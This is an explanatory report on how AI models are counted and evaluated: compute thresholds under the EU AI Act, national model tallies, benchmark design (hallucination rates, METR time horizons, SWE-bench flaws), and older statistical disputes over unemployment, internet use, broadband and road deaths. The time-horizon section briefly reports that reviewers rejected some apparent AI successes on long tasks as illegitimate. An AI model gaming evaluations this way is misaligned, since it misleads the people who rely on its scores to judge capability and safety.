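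If the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, this is 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A company modifying a 405-billion-parameter model whose developer hasn't disclosed its compute would reach that after training on about 1.4 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of what the usual rule allows for the Llama model. On a literal reading of the one-third rule, three companies could also each add 30 percent of the original compute in turn, nearly doubling it, without any of them becoming the provider of a new model.

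Models that stay inside a company are the hardest to count. Epoch can only list those that are publicly known. The AI Act's duties apply to models on the EU market. The Commission considers a model used internally to be on the market if that use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. A model that a company used only for its own research might not qualify, even if it were more capable than any model on sale.

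Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model they plan to sell in the EU will cross the threshold. They usually know this before training starts, because they have to reserve the computing power. The Commission may therefore learn of some models long before the public does.

### Which operations to include

Developers often train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. The Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the larger model, but it does count the compute used to generate training data that isn't publicly accessible, even data the developer discards.

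Suppose the 405-billion-parameter model generates the 10 trillion tokens used to train an 8-billion-parameter model. Generating each token takes about two operations per parameter of the larger model.

| What the count includes | Small model's training compute |
|---|---|
| Its own training only, as if the data were public | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Also generating the data, if the developer keeps all of it | 8.6 × 10²⁴ |
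| Also generating the data, if the developer discards half | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Also training the larger model, which the EU excludes | 5.5 × 10²⁵ |

So the same small model could be above or below the EU line, depending on how much text its developer discarded. If the data were publicly accessible, the count would fall by a factor of about 35. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because a developer may be unable to tell it apart from other text on the internet.

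Compute used for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from scores, also counts when the learning directly changes the model's parameters, but compute used to train a separate scoring model does not. DeepSeek used about 20 percent of R1's compute for training after pre-training, according to Erben and colleagues. If a developer used the same share for a model whose pre-training took 8.5 × 10²⁴ operations, the total would be about 1.06 × 10²⁵. Applying the formula to the pre-training data alone would leave that model below the threshold.

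The Commission also excludes experiments that improve a model only through what researchers learn from them. That leaves out a great deal of computing. Epoch AI found that final training runs account for a small fraction of the computing companies use for research and development.

### Notable models and national totals

Epoch AI's *Inclusion* sets out when a model is notable. It has to meet only one of these criteria:

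- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 prices, or at least 1 percent of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
- more than a million monthly users
- the best performance to date, typically on a recognised test
- equivalent historical significance
- comparable importance in the judgement of Epoch's staff

The cost criterion becomes stricter over time. If the most expensive model so far cost $500 million, a new one would have to cost at least $5 million to qualify on cost. The citation threshold has also risen. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* required only 1,000 citations, and Epoch AI's *Changelog* does not record the increase. The increase probably matters more for older academic work than for recent models, since few papers gather even 1,000 citations in their first year.

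Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts the models on Epoch's list by country. It assigns a model to a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution there, so a joint American and Chinese model adds one to each country's total. For 2025, Stanford counted 50 notable models from the United States, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea.

OpenAI had 19 notable models that year, and Alibaba had 11. Epoch generally prefers the largest version in a family of models but includes others that are notable in their own right. If OpenAI's 19 models came from five pre-training runs, counting runs instead of models would cut the American total to 36. The Chinese total would probably fall too, because Alibaba also releases many related models.

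The Next Web (2026) reported that China's total had doubled from 15 the year before, while America's had grown more modestly. That 15 appears to come from the previous year's AI Index, which gave 40 American and 15 Chinese models for 2024, the same numbers that Fudan University cites. But the 2026 edition states that releases fell in every major region. The apparent doubling came from comparing the two editions, and Stanford warns in a footnote that their totals might not match. Epoch keeps adding older models to its database, so by February 2026, when Stanford took its data, the 2024 totals must have been above 50 for the United States and above 30 for China. Late additions for 2025 could also shrink or reverse the reported fall.

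### The United States and China in four units

The American lead over China is much larger among the models that needed the most compute than among notable models. Of the 33 models Epoch lists above 10²⁵ FLOP, 26 have American developers and 4 have Chinese ones, a ratio of 6.5 to 1, compared with 1.7 to 1 for notable models. The comparison is inexact because the two lists cover different periods and some of the 22 uncertain cases are Chinese, including the video models Kling and Seedance.

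Counting only models whose weights anyone can download could put China ahead of the United States. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI produced 43 notable models in 2025, and they offer their leading models mainly as paid services. If American developers kept the weights of 35 of their 50 models private and Chinese developers kept 10 of their 30 private, the United States would have 15 open-weight models and China would have 20.

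Comparisons based on official registrations are the most lopsided, because China's internet regulator has registered hundreds of generative AI services and the United States has no equivalent federal register. A registered service may be an app that runs on another company's model, so China's count shows how widely Chinese firms offer AI to the public and how China regulates them, but not how many capable models they have trained.

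| What adds one to the total | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| A notable model released in 2025 | 50 | 30 |
| A public model above 10²⁵, to about mid-2025 | 26 | 4 |
| A notable open-weight model in 2025 (invented split) | 15 | 20 |
| A service on a national register | None | Hundreds |

An official planning export controls on chips would learn most from the count of models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, because training them takes a lot of computing power. An official concerned about which country's models other governments and companies will build on should look at the count of open-weight models, preferably weighted by use. Neither count measures how good the best model is. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that the two countries' best models were close in March 2026, with Anthropic's leading by 2.7 percent.

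### Compute as a proxy for capability

The best argument for compute thresholds is that a developer can estimate compute before training, when there is no model to test yet. Erben and colleagues add that outsiders such as cloud providers could check the figure without seeing trade secrets. Using more compute also costs more, so a high threshold mostly spares small companies. Across many models, more compute has been associated with better average performance, although it poorly predicts how well a model does any particular task.

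Compute and capability are becoming less closely related. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, with nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4, performed comparably on several tests, largely because its data was carefully selected. As developers find more efficient methods, models below a fixed threshold will become more capable. That is a reason to lower the threshold, but doing so would capture even more models when the number above it is already growing.

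Compute is therefore better for deciding which models to examine first than for deciding which are dangerous. The AI Act partly allows for this. Providers of models above the compute threshold can argue that their model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission can designate a model below it. But under the current rules, providers of models below the threshold generally have no duty to notify the Commission, so the Commission or its scientific panel would have to notice such a model by other means, such as its test scores.

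## What counts as success on a capability test

Training compute is a poor guide to what a particular model can do, so buyers and regulators also look at capability scores, such as the share of programming problems a model solves. The tester must decide how many attempts the model gets, how long it can work, which tools it can use, what counts as a pass and which tasks stay in the total. Each of these choices can change the same model's score.

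### Attempts, effort, tools and denominators

If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. For *p* = 0.3 and five attempts, this is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent, so a tester could report 30 percent or 83 percent for the same model. If the tester required success on all five attempts, the figure would be 0.3⁵, or 0.2 percent.

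A bank worried about hackers should allow for many attempts, because an attacker only needs to get in once. A model that breaks into a system on 5 percent of independent attempts has a 92 percent chance of getting in at least once in 50. But a hospital that wants a model to write up every consultation needs it to succeed every time. Repeated attempts are also of little use to someone who can't tell which answer is right. A programmer can run five versions of a program and keep the one that works, but a patient given five different diagnoses has no similar way to choose between them.

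The formula exaggerates the benefit of repeated attempts when the model can't solve some of the tasks. The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI systems, gave OpenAI's GPT-5 tasks that take human experts between 90 minutes and three hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. If "sometimes" meant half the time, its score on one attempt would be 50 percent. The formula would predict 97 percent for five attempts, but the true figure would be 66 percent. Converting one kind of score into the other therefore requires results for each task.

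More effort can also raise a score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports both scores and times for OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent at about 40 minutes per task, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7 percent at about 75 minutes. If OpenAI had published only the scores, readers could not have ruled out that the new model scored higher because it worked for longer.

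Scores on the same test may not be comparable if the testing software or the number of problems counted differs. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that Epoch significantly upgraded the software it uses to run this programming test in February 2026, so part of any later improvement in scores may come from the upgrade. Epoch also uses only the 484 of the test's 500 problems that it could validate on its own systems. A model that solves 400 of them scores 82.6 percent, but would score 80 percent if the other 16 counted as failures.

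### The hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, publishes a "hallucination rate" that is easy to misread. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test behind it, which originally had 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Models answer without web search or other tools and are told that it is better not to answer than to answer wrongly. Another AI model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

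The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by all answers that were not fully correct:

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

Correct answers don't appear in this formula, so the rate can't tell a user how often the model is wrong. Here are two invented models, neither of which gives any partially correct answers:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
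| Right, out of all questions | 60% | 30% |
| Hallucination rate | 59% | 30% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 24% | 21% |
| Wrong, out of questions it answered | 28% | 41% |

Model A has nearly twice the hallucination rate of model B, but it is wrong on only slightly more questions. When model A answers, it is more likely than model B to be right.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives results for autumn 2026, including a net score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones). The firm's October post *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* adds a hallucination rate of 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. The other figures in the table are calculated from these.

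| Model and effort setting | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 65% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% at most | 2–4% | 4% | 46 at most |

In November, Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59 percent at maximum effort. This rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly, so it would mean wrong answers to 18 percent of all questions if the model got 70 percent right, and to 30 percent if it got only 50 percent right.

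Which model is best depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Fable 5.1 leads if only right answers matter. The net score adds a point for each right answer and subtracts a point for each wrong one, which puts Carbon first. Carbon overtakes Fable when the penalty for a wrong answer reaches about half a point. A student checking answers against a textbook might prefer Fable, while a pharmacist should probably prefer Carbon.

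Artificial Analysis (2025) defends penalising wrong answers by arguing that tests without a penalty encourage models to guess. But a low hallucination rate can also come from refusing to answer. *Why language models hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI, points out that a model that always says it doesn't know makes no errors. Such a model would have a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero, and that score would have put it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025.

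Some reports misdefine the rate. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, defines it as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It then gives Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54 percent and a rate of 88 percent, which add up to more than 100 percent. Under the correct definition, the model was wrong on about 40 percent of questions. The Decoder called the rate the share of false responses "among all incorrect attempts". Taken literally, that share would always be 100 percent.

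Even the share of all questions that a model gets wrong doesn't show how often it would be wrong in everyday use, because the testers chose hard questions. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' net scores fell. If a model got 600 of 1,000 questions right and the testers removed 200 of those, its accuracy would fall from 60 to 50 percent, but its hallucination rate wouldn't change.

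### Time horizons

METR's time horizon measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Newer estimates put the doubling time at about four months.

METR pays experienced professionals to attempt each task and usually takes the geometric mean time of the successful attempts as the task's length. It then runs each AI agent six times on each task, within limits on time and tokens, and fits a curve that predicts success from task length. The 50 and 80 percent horizons are the task lengths at which the predicted chance of success is 50 and 80 percent. They measure how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than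 people.

The curve is logistic in the logarithm of human time, so the odds of success on a task of length *t* are (*H*/*t*)ᵇ, where *H* is the 50 percent horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* relays METR's estimates for the best public models in early 2026: about 12 hours at 50 percent and 1.5 hours at 80 percent. If both figures lie on one curve, then 4 = 8ᵇ, so *b* is ⅔. That gives these chances of success:

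| Time a human expert needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 95% |
| 1.5 hours | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 31% |

The same curve puts the 99 percent horizon at about 44 seconds. METR doesn't publish that level, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could skew the result. But the calculation shows why a manager who needs near-perfect reliability shouldn't plan around the 12-hour figure.

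The gap between the 50 percent and 80 percent horizons has stayed wide. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) put the 80 percent horizon at about a quarter of the 50 percent one, and Metavert reports that the 50 percent horizon is four to ten times as long as the 80 percent one for more recent models. METR updated its measurements in November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours, and the gap is still four to ten times, the 80 percent horizon is between 4 and 10 hours.

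The choice of tasks greatly affects the numbers. When METR moved to the larger set of tasks described in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 percent and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent. The measured improvement between those two models therefore became 3.6 times as large, or nearly two extra doublings.

The way METR times people also affects its time horizons, though mostly their level rather than their trend. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that allowing for people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of that analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon.

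Equal percentage increases in time horizon may not represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in how hard they are for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

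METR has also run short of tasks hard enough to test the best models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a central estimate of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Estimates in this range are also sensitive to the statistical method. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent.

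Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, that prediction already looked too low. But Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16 percent of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours as illegitimate. Without that review, a model that truly solved 42 percent of such tasks could have appeared to solve half.

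### From test tasks to research work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how agents perform in the company's own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents working without help finished 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They completed 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models. A company could truthfully say that its models complete week-long tasks about half the time or that they complete three-hour tasks about half the time, depending on which set of tasks it used.

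Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that time horizons at 80 percent success are 33 times as long when based on test scores as OpenAI's internal figure, and 41 times as long as Google's. He concludes that charts like METR's badly mislead people about current capabilities. The comparison is rough, because he converts scores on Epoch's capability index into time horizons, and some tasks inside a company may be impossible as assigned.

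His figures are better evidence against applying METR's numbers to jobs than against the numbers themselves. METR chooses self-contained tasks with clear success criteria, and it warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a day of professional work. It likens its human timings to those of a new hire or freelancer, because an experienced employee who knows the project would often be faster.

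The November update includes work that depends more on judgment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe capabilities relevant to AI R&D as increasingly hard to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations in one exercise, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

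### Passing tests, merging code and satisfying a client

Most programming benchmarks count a solution as correct if it passes automated tests. SWE-bench Verified gives a model 500 past problems from open-source projects and checks its solutions with tests it can't see. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and urged other developers to do the same.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had failed to solve consistently. Engineers found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 percent). Some tests rejected correct solutions. In one case, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentioned. Other tests checked for features that the description didn't specify. The 82 flawed problems make up 16 percent of the benchmark,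 so a model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84 percent. The best score at the time was 80.9 percent.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of original fixes, and GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The benchmark therefore understated what models could do on some problems and overstated it on others, with no reason to expect the errors to cancel out.

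The company recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. Even a model that solved every sound task would need to pass about a third of the broken ones to score 80.3 percent. Some broken tasks have tests that an incomplete fix can pass, while others have tests that reject good work.

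Code can also pass every test and still be unacceptable to the people who maintain it. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, for poor quality or for breaking a project's conventions. At that rate, maintainers would accept about 40 percent of the changes from a model that scored 80 percent.

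FrontierCode 2.0, from the coding company Cognition, uses this stricter standard by grading whether a maintainer would merge the change. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 49.1 percent for Fable 5.2, the best result in its comparison. Artificial Analysis' version of the benchmark has only 132 tasks. With one attempt at each, chance alone could move a score near 50 percent by 8 or 9 points either way, so small differences between models mean little.

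The Remote Labor Index extends testing beyond software by measuring how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025), which introduced the index, reported 2.5 percent for the best agent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21 percent each for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

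| Test | What counts as success | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | The code passes hidden tests | 80.9%, early 2026 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | The code passes hidden tests | 80.3%, 2026 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | A maintainer would merge the change | 49.1%, November 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | The work is at least as good as a professional's | 41.3%, November 2026 |

The tasks and models also differ, so the grading rules explain only part of the spread. Scores on one index rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in 13 months, which is strong evidence of rapid progress because the standard for success stayed demanding.

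The latest figure doesn't mean that AI can do 41 percent of freelance work. An agent that completed 41 projects paying $100 each and failed 59 paying $1,000 each would have completed 41 percent of the projects but only 6.5 percent of the work by value. The index could also understate how useful an agent is, since a client might pay for a nearly finished design and spend an hour fixing it.

Employers can apply their own standard. Epoch tried six models on tasks from its own work, as Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that top its capability index. That result is useful to a research organisation deciding whether to replace an analyst, but it is little help in judging whether the models would speed up an analyst who checks their work.

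### Names and abilities

A benchmark has construct validity if it measures the ability its name suggests. A "reasoning" test might instead measure memory if its questions resemble the model's training data. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that researchers mostly report scores as if scores and capabilities were the same.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts two standard checks to 56 benchmarks. The first, convergent validity, requires tests of the same ability to give similar results. If two reasoning tests rank models in opposite orders, at least one is probably measuring something else. The second, discriminant validity, requires tests of different abilities to give different results. A reasoning test that always ranks models in the same order as a vocabulary test may be measuring general ability or the amount of training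 data.

Jackson and colleagues found in 2025 that some models that scored high on Artificial Analysis' general "Intelligence Index" did poorly on the company's knowledge test, while the much older Llama 3.1 405B did well. A buyer who needed reliable facts but looked only at the general index would have chosen badly.

Artificial Analysis has also checked whether publishing some of its questions inflates scores. Across 86 models, net scores on public and private questions correlated at 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average. This is good evidence against a large effect from leaked answers, but it doesn't show that the test reflects what professionals need to know.

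*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles about language model benchmarks, warns that weak validity can lead to policy that lacks robust evidence. The warning describes a risk, not a case of a government acting on a misread score. UNU's summary of the AI Index comes closest to an official document that quotes such scores, but it doesn't base any decisions on them.

The clearest examples of decisions that depend on test scores come from AI companies. OpenAI uses evaluations to decide whether to release a model and what safeguards it needs, and acknowledges that flawed tests can misrepresent how safe a model is. Underestimating a dangerous ability is usually worse than overestimating it. If a company required extra safeguards for any model that solved at least 50 percent of a set of hacking tasks, a model with a 30 percent chance of solving each task would, on average, score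 well below the threshold with one attempt per task. With two independent attempts, and a task counted as solved if either succeeded, it would score 51 percent on average.

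## How statistical agencies made contested counts comparable

Governments argued over how to count the unemployed, internet users and road deaths long before anyone tried to count AI systems. Some of those counts can now be reliably compared between countries and over decades. Others were wrong for years, in one case because officials were trying to correct an earlier error.

### Six unemployment rates

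Under the international definition, an unemployed person has no job, has done something to find one in the past four weeks or month, and is available to start work. The International Conference of Labour Statisticians' *Resolution concerning statistics of work, employment and labour underutilization* (2013) sets out this definition. The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, convenes the conference.

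One hour of paid work in the survey week is enough to make someone employed. This rule captures casual and part-time work, but it also means that a waiter whose shifts fall from 40 hours a week to one still counts as employed. The resolution therefore asks countries to publish at least two of four rates. Suppose 70 people in a town have jobs, and five of them work short hours and want more. Another five people are unemployed, and three want a job and could start but haven't looked for one. The ordinary unemployment rate is 5 out of 75, or 6.7 percent. The widest of the four rates also counts the five who want more hours and the three who haven't looked, which makes it 13 out of 78, or 16.7 percent.

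The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes six rates of labor underutilization together every month. The figures for 1994 come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2014), and the later ones from its *Alternative measures of labor underutilization* (2026).

| Measure | Who counts | January 1994 | May 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-1 | People unemployed for 15 weeks or longer | 2.3% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
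| U-2 | People who lost a job or finished a temporary one | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| U-3 (official rate) | All unemployed people | 6.6% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| U-4 | U-3 plus people who have given up looking because of the job market | 7.0% | 4.5% | 4.6% |
| U-5 | U-4 plus others who want a job and looked in the past year | 8.1% | 5.1% | 5.3% |
| U-6 | U-5 plus part-time workers who want full-time work | 11.8% | 7.8% | 8.1% |

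In May 2026 the widest measure was 4.5 times the narrowest. All six measures come from the same survey, so only their definitions make them differ. They usually move together, so almost any of them would show whether the job market is improving. But in May 2026 a policymaker who looked only at U-3, the official rate, would have seen no change from a year earlier and missed that the share of people unemployed for at least 15 weeks had risen by a fifth.

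Publishing several measures lets politicians pick the one that suits them, but it also makes that choice easy to spot, because anyone can look up the others.

### Britain's shrinking claimant count

In the 1980s Britain's best-known unemployment figure came from administrative records, not a survey. Officials counted people registered at jobcentres until October 1982, when registration became voluntary, and then switched to counting people who claimed benefits. In a parliamentary answer (Hansard, 1986), the government estimated that the switch lowered the total by 190,000. Leaving out people who had registered without claiming benefits removed 135,000, more up-to-date records removed 78,000, and including severely disabled people added 23,000.

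Changes to the benefit rules also affected the count. The 1983 Budget allowed 162,000 men, mostly aged 60 or over, to receive benefits or national insurance credits without attending an unemployment office, which removed them from the figures. The government's own estimates for the four main changes from 1979 to 1983 add up to a net reduction of about 369,000.

People disagreed about how many changes there had been because they counted different things as changes. The 1986 answer listed five that had discernibly affected the figures since 1979. Two years later a minister told Parliament there had been "only two changes" to the method of calculation (Hansard, 1988). By 1996 the government acknowledged nine large enough to require recalculating the series (Hansard, 1996). The campaign group Radical Statistics published a table with 20 entries for 1979 to 1988, including changes to benefits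 and one that enlarged the denominator of the unemployment rate. If 3 million people are unemployed, dividing by 27 million instead of 24 million lowers the rate from 12.5 to 11.1 percent.

Some of the changes made the figures more accurate. In 1986 the government found that the monthly count included about 65,000 people who were no longer unemployed. It removed most of them by compiling each month's figures two weeks later. Critics could reasonably point out that this lowered the total again, but the drop is weak evidence of why the government made the change.

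Government statisticians dealt with the breaks in series by recalculating figures back to 1971 as if the current coverage had always applied. This produced a consistent trend but could not show how many people would have counted as unemployed under the rules of 1979, which opposition politicians wanted to know. Tim Holt, director of the Office for National Statistics (ONS), declined to estimate that number in a letter printed in Hansard (1996), arguing that it would require "unwarranted speculation about the behaviour of individuals". His reason was sound, because people might have made different choices about work and benefits under the old rules.

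The better solution was a survey that used the ILO's three tests, under which a man who stops visiting a benefit office but keeps looking for work still counts as unemployed. Britain has published the results using the same definition since 1984. The ONS still publishes the claimant count but says it "does not attempt to measure unemployment" and is a useful guide to how unemployment differs between areas.

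### Internet users and internet subscriptions

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), another UN agency, defines an internet user as anyone who has used the internet in the last three months. The definition covers use on any device in any location, as Our World in Data's *Share of individuals using the internet* (2025) explains.

Subscriptions are easier to count than internet users. Operators know how many they have sold and report the number to regulators, while statistical offices have to run household surveys to find out how many people go online (ITU's *The ICT Development Index*). But subscriptions can overstate or understate the number of users. Someone with a work phone and a private phone has two mobile subscriptions, and a family of five may share one broadband line. In 2018 the world had more mobile phone subscriptions than people, according to ITU figures reported by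 infoDOCKET, even though only 47 percent of people in the Asia-Pacific region used the internet.

Surveys can also show who is online. TV Technology's *ITU* reports that 6 billion people used the internet in 2025, including 77 percent of men and 71 percent of women. Subscription records could not have revealed that gap because they don't show who in a household uses the connection.

The international series still relies partly on subscriptions. If a country has no survey, ITU estimates the number of users from subscriptions, national income and earlier data, according to the World Bank's *Indicator 17.8.1*. UNICEF's *Proportion of individuals using the Internet* warns that these estimates are less reliable than survey results. An official comparing two countries therefore needs to check whether both figures came from surveys.

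Respondents can also misunderstand the question. ITU's *Subgroup on improving the measurement of Internet users 2020 progress report* (2020) describes mobile phone users who have used messaging apps or social networks but tell interviewers they haven't used the internet in the last three months. Some don't know that the apps need the internet, and others don't think of apps with free data as the internet. The subgroup suggested either explaining the term "internet" first or asking a follow-up question about activities such as sending messages. It recommended using local examples and naming at least two brands for each activity, so that respondents don't mistake one app for the whole category.

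These changes keep the definition but raise the measured rate. Suppose 60 percent of people say yes to the original question and another 8 percent mention messaging only in the follow-up. If a statistical office published only the new total of 68 percent, the rate would appear to have grown when only the questions had changed. If it published both figures, readers could continue the old series and see how much the new question added.

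The same approach works for a change of reference period. Eurostat separates people who last went online within three months from those who last did so three to 12 months ago, according to AllThatStats' *Individuals*. A country whose older figures used a 12-month period can add the two groups to extend its old series, and use the first group alone for international comparisons.

*Sample composition*, from the commercial research firm GlobalWebIndex, treats definitions of an internet user with and without a 12-month limit as largely interchangeable, because few people go online and then stop for a year. That assumption is fair for a technology people use habitually, but poor for one that many people try once.

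### Homes with broadband

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began collecting broadband coverage by census block in 2014. If a provider could serve one home or business in a block, the FCC counted the whole block as served. GAO's *FCC Is Taking Steps to Accurately Map Locations That Lack Access* (2021) explains that this overstated coverage, particularly in rural areas, where blocks can be very large.

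An industry pilot in Missouri and Virginia showed how large the error could be. USTelecom, the providers' trade association, commissioned a list of individual buildings and compared it with the providers' coverage. Weiss, in *USTelecom and Partners Complete Broadband Mapping Initiative Pilot*, reported that up to 38 percent of rural locations in "served" blocks, more than 445,000 homes and businesses, had no service from the participating companies. USTelecom's *BMI Pilot Results* (2019) acknowledged that the true number may have been lower, because other companies could have served some of these locations. The providers had filed their data as the FCC's rules required, so the pilot was evidence that the rules were inadequate.

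The unit mattered because federal programmes used the data to decide which areas could receive subsidies. In 2020 Congress ordered the FCC to map individual locations. No existing dataset listed them all, and companies and states told GAO that the FCC would have to combine addresses, property boundaries, tax records and building outlines. The law also required a process for residents, states and tribal governments to challenge errors.

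The FCC launched the new map in 2022. The federal government then divided about $42 billion among the states according to how many unserved locations the map showed in each, as GAO's *Broadband Programs* (2025) describes. Counting by block, the old unit, could have distorted such a formula. Suppose two states each have 100,000 unserved homes. In the first, all of them are in blocks with no service, but in the second, 80,000 are in blocks where a neighbour has broadband. Counting by block would find 100,000 unserved homes in the first state and 20,000 in the second, so the first would get $1 billion of a $1.2 billion fund instead of $600 million.

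The new map still depends on provider reports, and GAO found that the FCC had not documented or assessed whether its checks were good enough. CircleID's *America's Broadband Blind Spot* describes an audit of more than 109,000 addresses that found the FCC had undercounted people without broadband by 33 percent. The audit counted a home as served only if the household could buy a plan, while the FCC accepts a provider's statement that it could deliver service. Part of the 33 percent may therefore come from the audit's stricter definition.

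Another dispute is over which technologies to include. FCC (2026) figures show that 96.9 percent of Americans can get land-based broadband with download speeds of 100 megabits per second and upload speeds of 20, and that satellite coverage at those speeds reaches 99.7 percent. Counting satellite therefore cuts the share of people without access from 3.1 percent to 0.3 percent at most. Gomez (2026), in *Statement of Commissioner Anna Gomez*, called the satellite figure misleading because fewer than half of satellite users actually experienced those speeds in 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Pleased With Pace of Broadband Deployments* reports the underlying finding as a share of time rather than a share of users, with users getting those speeds 44.7 percent of the time. Either measure supports her point that coverage on a map doesn't guarantee the advertised speed.

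### Deaths within 30 days

Some crash victims die in hospital weeks later, so the number of road deaths depends on how long after a crash deaths are counted. The international rule includes anyone who dies within 30 days of the crash, except by suicide. Spain and Portugal used to count only people who died at the scene, and France counted only those who died within seven days, according to SWOV's *To what extent are international data comparable and reliable*.

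Statisticians use conversion factors to make such figures comparable, as UNDRR's *Road Traffic Accident* explains. Each factor is the number of deaths within 30 days divided by the number within the country's own period. If 80 of every 100 people who die within 30 days die at the scene, the factor for a country that counts only deaths at the scene is 100 ÷ 80, or 1.25. If that country reports 2,000 deaths, the 30-day estimate is 2,500.

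The factor can become outdated. Suppose ambulances improve, and 10 of the 80 people who would have died at the scene now die in hospital a week later. The country would report 70 deaths at the scene, and the old factor would convert that to 87.5 deaths within 30 days. Road deaths would seem to have fallen by 12.5 percent, even though the same number of people had died. A country that converts its figures this way needs to periodically follow a sample of victims for 30 days and update the factor.

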